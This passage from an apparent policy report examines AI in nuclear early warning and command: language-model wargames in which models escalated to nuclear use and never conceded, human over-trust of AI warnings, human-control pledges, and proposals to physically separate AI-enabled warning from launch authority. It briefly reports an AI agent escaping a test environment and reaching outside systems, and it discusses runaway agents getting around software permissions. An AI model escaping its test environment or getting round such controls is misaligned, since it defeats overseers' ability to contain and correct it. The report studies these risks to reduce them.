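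The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level. Games a model played against a copy of itself count twice, so each model has 14 appearances.

| Model | Nuclear signalling, such as alerts | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
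| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because the game sometimes replaced a player's move with a harsher one to imitate accidents. Such accidents happened in 86% of games. Only the player whose move was replaced knew it was an accident, so it looked like a deliberate escalation to the opponent.

News reports emphasized a 95% figure that sources describe differently. Payne reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of games. King's College London described this as threats of nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios, while Panda and Reddie, two critics of such games, say that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games.

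Deadlines seem to have made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. When one side made a nuclear move, the other backed down only about a quarter of the time.

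Earlier models had escalated in games like this. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had five models run invented countries. Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em* reports that all five were willing to recommend nuclear weapons, though Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, describe nuclear use in that study as rare. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario altered their choices.

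Jensen and colleagues then tested eight newer models from American and Chinese companies on 151 multiple-choice scenarios. They asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. They compared the models only with one another, since they had no answers from human experts. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers. Every model chose nuclear use itself less than 2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

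GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models cannot explain its much higher rate in Payne's games. Part of the gap arises because Payne counts whole games, which lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn, it would use one in about 28% of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the set-up, because Payne's models faced an opponent who retaliated, while Jensen's answered one question at a time.

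The inconsistency that Jensen and colleagues found matters more to a warning centre than the overall rate. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two headquarters could ask the same model the same question and receive conflicting advice, and an officer who asked only once would not see the inconsistency. Consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

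Models also chose a nuclear option more often when they advised North Korea (31% of answers on average) than when they advised the United States (10%). Some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the rate by up to eight percentage points, depending on the model.

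The simulations apply more directly to language models that summarise intelligence, predict a rival's moves or draft options for a staff officer than to a program that separates rocket plumes from sunlight. Such a program does not decide how a country should act against an opponent, and none of these results measure how well AI would classify a missile track.

### What the critics say

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think it is a category error to treat these simulations as wargames. Militaries hold wargames to find out how and why people reason as they do under pressure, and a game without people can only provide data about language models. Panda and Reddie are also unsurprised that the models escalate, because the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to accept a defeat or end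 a nuclear war after a few strikes. Governments also publicly exaggerate how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials keep their doubts private. A model trained on published text would have learned about the threats but not those doubts.

This explanation is plausible, though Panda and Reddie admit that it is hard to know why a model behaves as it does. Even if it is correct, the behaviour is still a risk. A model with a one-sided picture of nuclear strategy could show the same bias when summarising what a rival is likely to do next, and the bias would be harder to notice there than in a game.

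AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) objects on political grounds that the simulations test a role no leader would give to a machine. It argues that politicians do not hand over the most important decision of their lives, and that authoritarian rulers are even less inclined to share power. The essay cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. It argues that human miscalculation is the more likely danger, and that AI errors, deception and faster weapons make it worse.

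Payne accepts much of this. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. He also writes in his paper that simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning. Jensen and colleagues reply that they never meant their multiple-choice questions to imitate real use; fixed answers let them change one thing at a time. When they added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation, so the fixed list did force some choices.

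The critics are right that the games cannot predict how a war between governments would go. Payne's rules may also have encouraged escalation, since every game ended with a winner, and GPT-5.2 showed restraint in its open-ended games against other models and lost them all. But if people miscalculate because of what AI tells them, as the critics argue, the experiments on human trust become more important.

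### The person as a second source

A person who reads an AI warning is a partial check on it. Most of Tao's participants ignored the trusted adviser's false alarm, and the cadets seldom switched to a wrong identification. But the check is independent only if people are no more likely to make a mistake after the software has made it, and Tao's participants were more than three times as likely.

Bayes' rule shows what this does to the value of a human confirmation. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer would confirm 95% of real attacks. Suppose also that officers wrongly confirm a false alarm as often as Tao's participants chose to strike, which is 8.8% of the time when they judge the evidence alone and 31.4% when they have a trusted AI's opinion. A confirmation then multiplies the odds of a real attack by

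$$\frac{0.95}{0.088} \approx 11 \quad \text{(judging alone)} \qquad \frac{0.95}{0.314} \approx 3 \quad \text{(with a trusted AI)}$$

In the earlier example of a sensor with one false alarm in 10,000 hours, a single alarm meant about a 1% chance of attack. Confirmation by an officer who judged without the AI would raise that to about 10%, but confirmation by one who trusted the AI would raise it to only 3%. An alarm from a second sensor with independent errors raised it to 99%. If two officers had read the same AI assessment, an error in it could also mislead both, which would be a common-mode failure.

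Even these figures apply only if the officer can see the evidence. Kahn and colleagues excluded the harder aircraft pictures when they measured over-trust, because participants had no way to check the AI's answers on them. An officer who sees only the software's conclusion cannot check it either, so the officer's agreement is no further evidence that the alarm is correct. The commanders in the Chinese ship episode were apparently in this position.

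People may also be more likely to follow advice if they see it before making their own judgement. In the aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before seeing the adviser's suggestion. Tao's participants saw the AI's assessment together with the indicators, before making a judgement, and followed it more often. The tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure that the order was the reason. A better test would give serving warning officers the same sensor data and vary only whether they recorded a judgement before seeing the AI's assessment.

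## Pledges and laws on human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have responded to the risk of AI in nuclear systems mainly by promising that people will stay in control. Some of these promises cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the warnings and intelligence that inform it. In Tao's experiment, everyone who ordered a strike because of the AI adviser's false assessment had full control of the decision, so a promise about the decision alone would not have stopped them.

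### "Informing and executing"

The United States promised in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's statement of nuclear policy, to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. On Blair's timeline, informing covers the warning crews' ratings and the president's briefing, and executing covers everything from encoding the order to the launch. A pledge about "the decision to use" nuclear weapons covers only the few minutes between those two stages.

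*Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) collects most of the wordings in this table. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons.

| Text | Operative words | Does it cover the information behind the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | A human "in the loop" for actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions | Yes, where the action is "critical" |
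| Joint paper by France, the UK and the US, 2022 | "Human control and involvement" for the same kinds of action | Yes, where the action is "critical" |
| US political declaration on military AI, published version, 2023 | None on nuclear weapons | No |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, section 1638 | "Positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No |
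| UN General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | "Human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, for warning systems that count as part of NC3 |
| Russian report to the treaty review conference, 2026 | Human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| US report to the same conference, 2026 | A human "in the loop" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |

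Even the broad 2022 wording has gaps. It applies only to "critical" actions, and officials decide which actions those are. The confidence rating that warning crews give at minute four surely counts as critical. A language model's summary of troop movements from three weeks earlier might not, although it could raise everyone's estimate of the chance of an attack before any alarm sounds. An officer can also be "in the loop" without being in control, for example by forwarding the software's result without looking at the sensor data.

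### How the wording became narrower

In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former American officials describe how the broad wording came about. In 2021, a national commission on AI recommended limits on AI in nuclear decisions. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested that the government promise not to use AI for such decisions. He remembers defence officials finding the idea odd because they could not see why anyone would want to use AI that way. He thinks the sentence got into the posture review almost because those officials had more important concerns.

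The State Department then tried to get more countries to make the same promise. Its 2023 draft of a political declaration on military AI, a set of voluntary guidelines for any country to endorse, called for human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" nuclear decisions. The published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. One plausible reason is that nearly all the countries the United States hoped would join have no nuclear weapons. The 2022 promises still stood, but endorsing the declaration added no nuclear commitment.

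American officials also worked for about two years to get a similar promise from China. Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on the National Security Council, describes the sentence that Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024 as much simpler and less expansive than the American one. He considers it a success that both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting, but he would not call it an agreement. According to Saalman, China went back to an older and vaguer formula in its November 2025 white paper, human control over "relevant weapon systems". That wording may not cover software that interprets radar data, which is not obviously a weapon system.

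In section 1638, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action when officers execute the president's decisions. This policy covers only the steps after the decision, such as the crews' authentication of the order, and not the information the president received beforehand. A president who relied on a false AI assessment and then gave a proper order would still meet the requirement. Because the section is a statement of policy rather than a detailed rule, it also does not specify which checks officers should make.

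In 2026, Russia and the United States reported on human control to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under the treaty, five nuclear-armed states promise to pursue disarmament and the other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Russia's report refers to strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders, which sounds like a promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons. The sentence Kimball quotes refers to "the field of nuclear weapons," which could include early warning, but it does not commit Russia to having a person check a warning.

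The American report kept the word "informing", so the broad promise survived the change from Biden to Trump. This matters because Saalman notes that the Trump administration had not released a nuclear posture review of its own. But while the 2022 promise applied to "all actions critical to" informing and executing, the 2026 version leaves out those four words. This removes the question of what counts as critical, but it might let a government argue that one person anywhere in the process is enough. The drafters may only have wanted a shorter sentence. The conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row.

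### Keeping the pledge during a false alarm

The following case is hypothetical. A country runs its satellite and radar data through one AI model.

1. Sunlight reflects off high clouds. The model classifies the reflections as ten missiles, then interprets doubtful radar tracks as the same missiles. It reports an attack with high confidence.
2. A duty officer has two minutes to respond and sees only the model's conclusion. The officer passes it on.
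3. A language model drafts a briefing, which leaves out the model's poor record in that kind of light. A general reads it to the country's leader.
4. The leader asks questions, thinks for several minutes and orders a strike. Crews check the order's codes and launch.

People made the decision and carried it out, so the country kept the Biden–Xi promise. If the country was the United States, it also complied with the quoted words of section 1638. Yet nobody checked the warning against the sensor data, and the apparent agreement between two sensors came from a single source.

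Whether the country kept the broader promise depends on how one reads step 2, in which the officer helped inform the leader but had no means of noticing the mistake. A government could say that a person was in the loop throughout. A critic could reply that nobody controlled the information, and would have a stronger case under the 2022 joint paper, which requires "control" as well as "involvement". The phrase "informing and executing" therefore applies the promise to the right stage but doesn't specify what the person at that stage has to do. At a minimum, the officer would need to see the separate sensor readings and have the authority to reject the software's conclusion.

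Saalman notes another difficulty with shared equipment. The United States speaks of "human control" over nuclear decisions but only "human judgement" over the use of conventional force. If nuclear and conventional headquarters used the same fusion software, it would be unclear which standard applied to a label that a conventional command put on a shared map.

### Resolution 80/23

A UN General Assembly resolution went further than any of the joint statements, but no state with nuclear weapons supported it. Mexico proposed the resolution, and the Assembly's disarmament committee approved it on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It was the Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in NC3.

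The UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not those systems use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other countries voluntarily how they apply those policies. The introductory paragraphs address information as well as launch orders, warning of hallucinations, misleading outputs, automation bias and distortions in the setting where leaders decide.

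The demand covers early warning under the American definition of NC3, which includes warning satellites and radars. A state with a narrower definition could apply the demand only to the equipment that carries orders. Under either definition, the demand would leave out ordinary ISR. The chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo in 2026 was not part of any nuclear command system, so the resolution would not have applied to it.

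The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea) and the other three (China, India and Pakistan) abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records that Argentina and Burundi, which have no nuclear weapons, had also voted against it in committee.

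France and the United Kingdom voted against the resolution even though it approvingly cites their own promise about "informing and executing", so they are very unlikely to have objected to human control itself. The resolution also reaffirms that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, which governments that rely on nuclear deterrence may have found as hard to accept as anything about AI. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, from an Indian research institute, describes the resolution as a cautious step towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry and by the divide between countries with and without nuclear weapons.

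General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and none of the nine countries that would have to act voted for this one. The resolution put the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next annual session, which opened in September 2026. Kimball judged that separate UN consultations on military AI in general, held under another resolution from 2025, had been inconclusive as of July.

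### Trump and Xi in 2026

The US and China announced no pledge on AI and nuclear weapons at their September 2026 summit in Washington. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), China's official list of the September results, includes a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the White House also announced the AI dialogue and said both sides would call the technology "super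 intelligence".

The crisis memorandum might protect against a false strategic warning better than another statement about human control would, because an American officer who doubted an AI report about Chinese launchers could ask a Chinese officer about it. The Chinese officer might not answer honestly, however.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Since a nuclear strike is a major military action, this would repeat the 2024 promise and extend it to large conventional operations. It would not cover the information people use to make these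 decisions, such as the chatbot's mistake that people acted on when they planned to board the Chinese ship, even though they were involved at every stage.

There is also less evidence of a shared commitment than in 2024, when both governments published the same sentence. Bessent spoke as if describing an agreed text, but the Chinese account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wants the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but does not mention military decisions. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

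Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, and the three leaders signed a declaration that day. Its full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, note that the declaration sets no time frame and contains no arms control commitments. They add that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is far smaller than the other two countries', so even an undated promise of dialogue is a small change. The three governments could use that dialogue to discuss what human control means.

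### Why governments keep the wording general

American officials want to use AI to inform nuclear decisions. McGuire calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" and expects AI to greatly benefit early warning. He thinks the essential rule is that the president should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Admiral Correll, the head of STRATCOM, told a House subcommittee in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were already "integral" to the command's mission because they help it interpret vast amounts of data. A pledge that only people may inform the president would rule out this work and the rule-based software that has filtered warning data for decades.

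This is a good reason not to ban AI, but a weaker reason to leave "human control" undefined. A government could allow AI in early warning and still promise that an officer will check the AI's conclusions against the sensor data.

Officials may also want to keep their options open in case a nuclear war begins. McGuire thinks leaders would delegate decisions after the first nuclear use, and that AI might make some of them. Vaddi imagines a president approving one broad option and autonomous weapons already in the region then finding and hitting their own targets. He stresses that no American nuclear delivery system works this way now. If a pledge or law had detailed wording about "executing" a decision, a government would have to say whether one approval could cover all those strikes.

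Diplomacy also encourages vague wording. McGuire describes China as rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy, so the Americans accepted a short sentence rather than get nothing. China's leaders also have reason to be cautious, because explaining exactly how their people check a warning would show an enemy where to interfere. Saalman finds India's officials reluctant even to discuss nuclear uses of AI.

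The Trump administration also distrusts international rules for AI. In 2025 it voted against the broader UN resolution on military AI, although the United States had voted for a similar one the year before. Klare reports that its delegation warned of a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That objection was not about the nuclear resolution, but a government with this view is unlikely to want the UN to define human control over its warning systems.

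### Why other countries cannot check

Pledges about nuclear weapons are easier to verify when they concern large objects. Kimball wants the five nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to freeze their numbers of strategic launchers, partly because each could count the others' launchers using its own intelligence. Pledges on human control are harder to verify because a satellite that can photograph a new silo cannot show what software a warning centre runs or whether the officer using it read the sensor data.

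To verify the narrow promise, inspectors would have to confirm that no software can issue a launch order, which would require examining the codes, communications and procedures that a state guards most closely. To verify the broad promise, they would also have to examine the warning software and the records of who saw what during past alarms. An inspector who learned which signals a warning model ignores would also know how to hide an attack from it. Vaddi thinks that anyone trying to make these promises concrete must first understand how each military uses AI, which he notes is a well-kept secret.

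Even an inspection might prove little. A state could demonstrate one version of its software and run another, or change the approved version a week later. Records might show that an officer pressed "confirm" after 20 seconds, but not whether the officer checked the evidence or just trusted the machine. Honest governments face this problem too, because a military could believe it had kept a person in control when automation bias had made that person's approval nearly automatic.

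Saalman finds that foreign analysts can learn more about which Chinese, Indian and American systems use AI from technical journals, news reports and company publicity than from official policy. But the journals, reports and publicity seldom reveal the stage at which a person can overrule the software.

A country's own legislature can learn more than foreign governments can. In 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater could find out which screens had shown false missiles and what the duty officers did about them by questioning the people involved. Congress could ask similar questions about AI today, such as how often warning officers have rejected a model's conclusion and what evidence they used. The answers might reassure Americans, but Chinese officials would have to trust whatever the Pentagon agreed to publish.

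## Proposals to separate AI-enabled warning from nuclear command

Promises of human control do not specify what the person in control must be able to see and do. On 14 July 2026, at a meeting of Nobel laureates and nuclear experts outside Rome, Kimball called such promises necessary but insufficient. He proposed that software that assists nuclear early warning stay "physically disconnected from nuclear launch authority". A military can build this separation, and its own inspectors can check it without judging anyone's intentions.

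Much of the detailed work remains to be done. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* calls earlier recommendations "tentative and scattershot" and describes a joint project with Kimball's Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The three groups plan to draft a menu of specific policies and test them in tabletop exercises on the American system. They will then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether the same policies would work there.

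### A physical gap before the launch order

Under "no control link", warning software would run on computers with no cable, radio link or shared account connecting them to the terminals that send launch orders, so a person would have to read one screen and type on another. Kimball would add automatic "tripwires" that block any step towards nuclear use unless a person has approved it. He would also keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets. Hays describes permissive action links, electronic locks that already stop crews from arming most US nuclear weapons without a code. Their designers wanted to leave time for human oversight, and he worries that software built for speed could remove that delay.

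The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) cites a recent incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and reached outside systems as a reason not to rely on assurances about how a model will behave. The incident did not show that a language model could break into nuclear command. But a model or an intruder may find a way around a software permission, and having no physical connection between the systems leaves much less to exploit. Hruby and Miller (2021) warn in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that attackers might still corrupt data even in systems that seem unconnected to the outside world.

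The United States would lose little by separating AI-enabled warning from nuclear command, and even people who want much more AI in NC3 accept the separation. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Sarah Mineiro, formerly of the Pentagon, argued for AI across "just about the entire NC3 system" but not for releasing weapons automatically. A government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders might think it would lose more. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told ChinaTalk that Russia has an automated system because it does not trust its people to carry out a launch order. He thinks the United States has much less use for one.

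Separating warning from command does not change the content of a warning. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that turns satellite and radar data into a confident recommendation to a national leader. The leader would have full control over the decision but only the machine's conclusion to base it on. Chaudhry and Klein (2023), of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, think people are unlikely to contradict an AI system that reports a nuclear launch. If they are right, disconnection would provide almost no protection in a false alarm.

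Critics of separation probably overstate the risk that people will defer to AI warnings. In Tao's experiment, 31% of the people with a trusted AI adviser followed its false alarm and ordered a strike. Software wired directly to the weapons would have struck every time, so separation prevented about two-thirds of the mistaken attacks in that game. Separation would also stop a launch that no person wanted, whether caused by a software fault, an intruder or a runaway agent. These benefits justify its low cost, but a 31% chance of nuclear war after a false alarm is still unacceptable.

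### Keeping conventional software out

Kimball lists the merging of nuclear and conventional networks as a danger, partly because someone could misconfigure software meant for conventional operations and cause accidental nuclear use. A complete split would go against the Pentagon's plans, so the practical question is which elements the two networks should share. Hruby and Miller quote General John Hyten, then the second most senior American officer, as saying in 2020 that NC3 would keep some things separate but also operate "in significant elements of JADC2", the earlier name for the joint command network.

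A strict version would give NC3 its own computers, software and update schedule. Engineers would let data cross only at a few guarded points, through one-way links. A typical one-way link, or data diode, is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An outward link lets NC3 send a missile warning to troops in danger without receiving anything back. An inward link lets intelligence enter, and nobody can use it to take information out, but it does not check whether the intelligence is true and could still carry malicious code.

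Strict separation would have drawbacks beyond the expense of extra equipment. Hruby and Miller cite reports that NORAD was working with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit on Pathfinder, an AI system that fuses data from military, commercial and government sensors. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that the same unit has since announced plans for software that finds connections human analysts might miss. With separate networks, the military would have to build such tools twice or go without them in nuclear warning. Separation could also keep the warning crew from seeing intelligence that can refute an alarm, such as a rival's announcement of a missile test for that morning.

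Lin suggests a cheaper kind of separation, in which the rest of the system still works if people remove the AI. A command could test this by switching the AI off for a shift and giving the crew a simulated alarm. The test will get harder to pass as the military adds sensors. Hruby and Miller think people may be unable to process the data from a large sensor network in time, in which case switching off the AI would leave the crew with less usable information than it has today.

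### Labels that lead back to the data

Shanahan proposes that American leaders require disclosure whenever someone has used generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. The European Leadership Network goes further, proposing that leaders know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence level, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

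Each claim would need to carry a record of the photograph or sensor reading behind it, the software version and the analyst who checked the result. If a language model summarised ten reports, the system would block distribution of any summary that had lost these records. Analysts would spend time every day maintaining the records, mostly for claims that turn out to be right.

Mineiro says AI already processes signals from missile-warning sensors, so a literal labeling rule could put "AI-derived" on almost every line of a display, which would make the label uninformative. Limiting the label to generative AI, as Shanahan does, avoids this problem but leaves out image-recognition software, which could mistake fuel trucks for missile launchers. A better label would give the type of software and, as the experiment with West Point cadets suggested, its test record.

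Tracing also has limits. When the moderator asked Mineiro whether people could always find out who was responsible for an AI-influenced input, she answered, "No. You would not." Paul Scharre, her opponent in the debate, pointed out that a language model's explanation of its answer may differ from what produced it. The record therefore has to lead back to the sensor data. Even a perfect record would not help if the photograph showed a decoy, or if a person had made the mistake without any AI.

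### Waiting for a second kind of sensor

The two-source rule would keep strike options from a leader until two kinds of sensor agree. It extends existing American practice and is not one group's proposal. Hruby and Miller, by contrast, suggest that if satellites had already seen launch preparations at a site, analysts could send a warning as soon as an infrared satellite detected a launch there, then correct it if radar found nothing. This would give leaders as much time as possible, but it would let an ambiguous photograph replace the second sensor, even though the preparations might have been for a test. A compromise is to send the early warning, so that leaders could use the extra minutes to phone their rivals, but withhold strike options until a second kind of sensor has confirmed the attack.

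The rule's drawbacks are greatest when radar detects a weapon late, as with hypersonic glide vehicles. Hruby and Miller think two different types of space-based sensor might provide the confirmation instead of radar.

Other countries could copy a Russian procedure. According to Hruby and Miller, Russia's system automatically sends a launch alert to the leadership, while the duty officer reports the alert through a separate channel and can argue for blocking it. This channel lets a crew dispute a warning without having to stop the system first.

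### One design from sensor to leader

A military could combine all four forms of separation in one system. The hypothetical design below uses times from Blair's reconstruction of an American launch decision.

1. In the first minute, a ground station copies the satellite data to two sets of computers before any software interprets them.
2. The conventional channel applies fixed rules that engineers can read. It receives nothing from the AI channel.
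3. A different contractor builds the AI channel. It uses one model for satellite data and another for radar data, so that neither result can influence the other. Intelligence enters this channel through a one-way link.
4. Both channels send their results through one-way links to the warning crew's screens. The crew first sees the sensor readings and the conventional result, and records a confidence rating.
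5. The AI result then appears with its label, which includes its test record in similar conditions. The crew can change its rating, but the system keeps the original.
6. By minute four, the crew applies the rule for disagreements and reports to the commanders.
7. Whoever briefs the leader says which sensors have detected missiles, which have not, and which claims came from AI. The strike options stay closed until two kinds of sensor agree.
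8. If the leader orders a strike, officers type the order into equipment that has no connection to either channel.

"Visible raw data" would have to mean a simple on-screen picture of where the heat was, how bright it was and how it moved, along with the position of the sun, because nobody could read millions of unprocessed pixels in a minute. The software that draws this picture should be simple enough for engineers to check line by line.

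| Conventional channel | AI channel | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | Calls the conference; counts the two results as one source if they come from the same sensor |
| Attack | False alarm | Calls the conference, reports the disagreement and checks the AI's reason against the sensor data |
| No attack | Attack | Alerts a senior officer and turns other sensors towards the launch site; nobody opens strike options |
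| No attack | No attack | Keeps watching |

Suppose sunlight on high clouds again looks like ten missiles. The bright points cross the conventional channel's thresholds, so it reports an attack. If the AI model has learned to recognise reflections, it identifies the attack report as a false alarm and cites the angle of the sun, which the crew can check in seconds. If the model makes the same mistake as the conventional software, the crew still has only one source. The leader hears that satellites report ten missiles and that radar could not have seen them yet. Some minutes later the radars find nothing. The strike options stay closed throughout.

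The table requires much less evidence for waking people up than for discussing a strike. Suppose each channel detects 99% of real attacks and gives one false alarm every 10,000 hours, and their mistakes are independent. Acting on an alarm from either channel would then catch 99.99% of attacks but double the false alarms, to about one every seven months. Waiting for both to agree would miss about 2% of attacks. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because both channels use the same sensors and the two contractors might test their software on the same simulated attacks.

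Having two channels means paying two contractors and certifying two systems. Recording a first judgement might take half a minute of the three that the crew has. If the AI is right for years, officers may start to type in any rating and wait for its answer, which would defeat the purpose of step 4. The most serious risk is the case in the third row of the table. The fixed rules might not recognise how a new weapon behaves, and only the AI channel would then give a correct warning. Strike options would stay closed until another kind of sensor detected the weapon, perhaps too late to launch the ICBMs.

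### Reviewing the whole system

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls on every nuclear-armed state to examine its nuclear and related systems for ways AI could contribute to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. These fail-safe reviews would be comprehensive, independent and repeated at intervals. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but AI weakens both assumptions. Developers of advanced AI and nuclear operators also often know little about each other's fields.

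The assembly that Kimball addressed had more than 200 participants, who adopted the Rome Declaration on 16 July 2026. The declaration calls for fail-safe reviews, meaningful human control, crisis communications and longer decision times. It also calls for a treaty against "the reckless integration of artificial intelligence" into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The word "reckless" makes the treaty easy to support but hard to apply, since McGuire and Kimball would disagree widely about which uses are reckless. The European Leadership Network expects treaty talks to take time and recommends starting with national reviews and agreements on crisis communication. It wants each review to examine whether someone could corrupt the data, whether people can still interrupt the software, and who is responsible when it fails.

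*AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) also proposes technical talks between nuclear-armed states on automated firebreaks, regular reports by their military officials, and independent audits. Lin doubts that any international agreement on AI in nuclear command could be verified. But he thinks each country can reduce the risks of its own AI without one, and a government can review its own warning centre without trusting its rivals.

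An American version might start with the Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*. It recommends testing AI tools with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulating attacks on the software and its users together. These tests would reveal much more than a laboratory accuracy score. The memo would have STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office carry out the assessments, although STRATCOM also wants to use the tools. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's insistence on independent assessments is a sensible correction, provided that the reviewers are cleared to see the real system.

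Reviewers would also need criteria for judging risk. Lin considers an AI tool less risky if mistakes would do little harm, companies already use something similar, people have time to check the output, and it can be tested against a clear right answer. It also helps if the system can run without the tool and people can limit the damage when it fails. Software that recognises rocket plumes can be tested against a clear right answer, because militaries regularly test missiles, but people would have little time to check its output and a mistake could do serious harm. Software that predicts whether a rival intends to attack leaves more time for checking, but nobody can test it against a clear right answer, and Lin considers judgements of intent inherently risky for AI.

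### The case for AI throughout NC3

McGuire's one firm line is that a human should make the president's first decision to use nuclear weapons. He argues that keeping the decision human takes a few very stressful minutes, while automating it would add a great deal of risk for little gain. He sees no equally clear line anywhere else in the system. In the same conversation, his former colleague Pranay Vaddi said that a model might combine intelligence faster and more accurately than people do, and that even a few minutes matter.

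Mineiro similarly argues that computers should find patterns in huge amounts of data and calculate flight paths, because they are good at it and this would leave people more time to judge. She is less enthusiastic about generative AI and does not want it to write nuclear responses.

Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reject false missile tracks. AI could also compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, or detect a faulty sensor from odd patterns in its readings. Fault detection looks especially useful, because equipment failures have caused several false alarms and an engineer can confirm a fault by inspecting the sensor.

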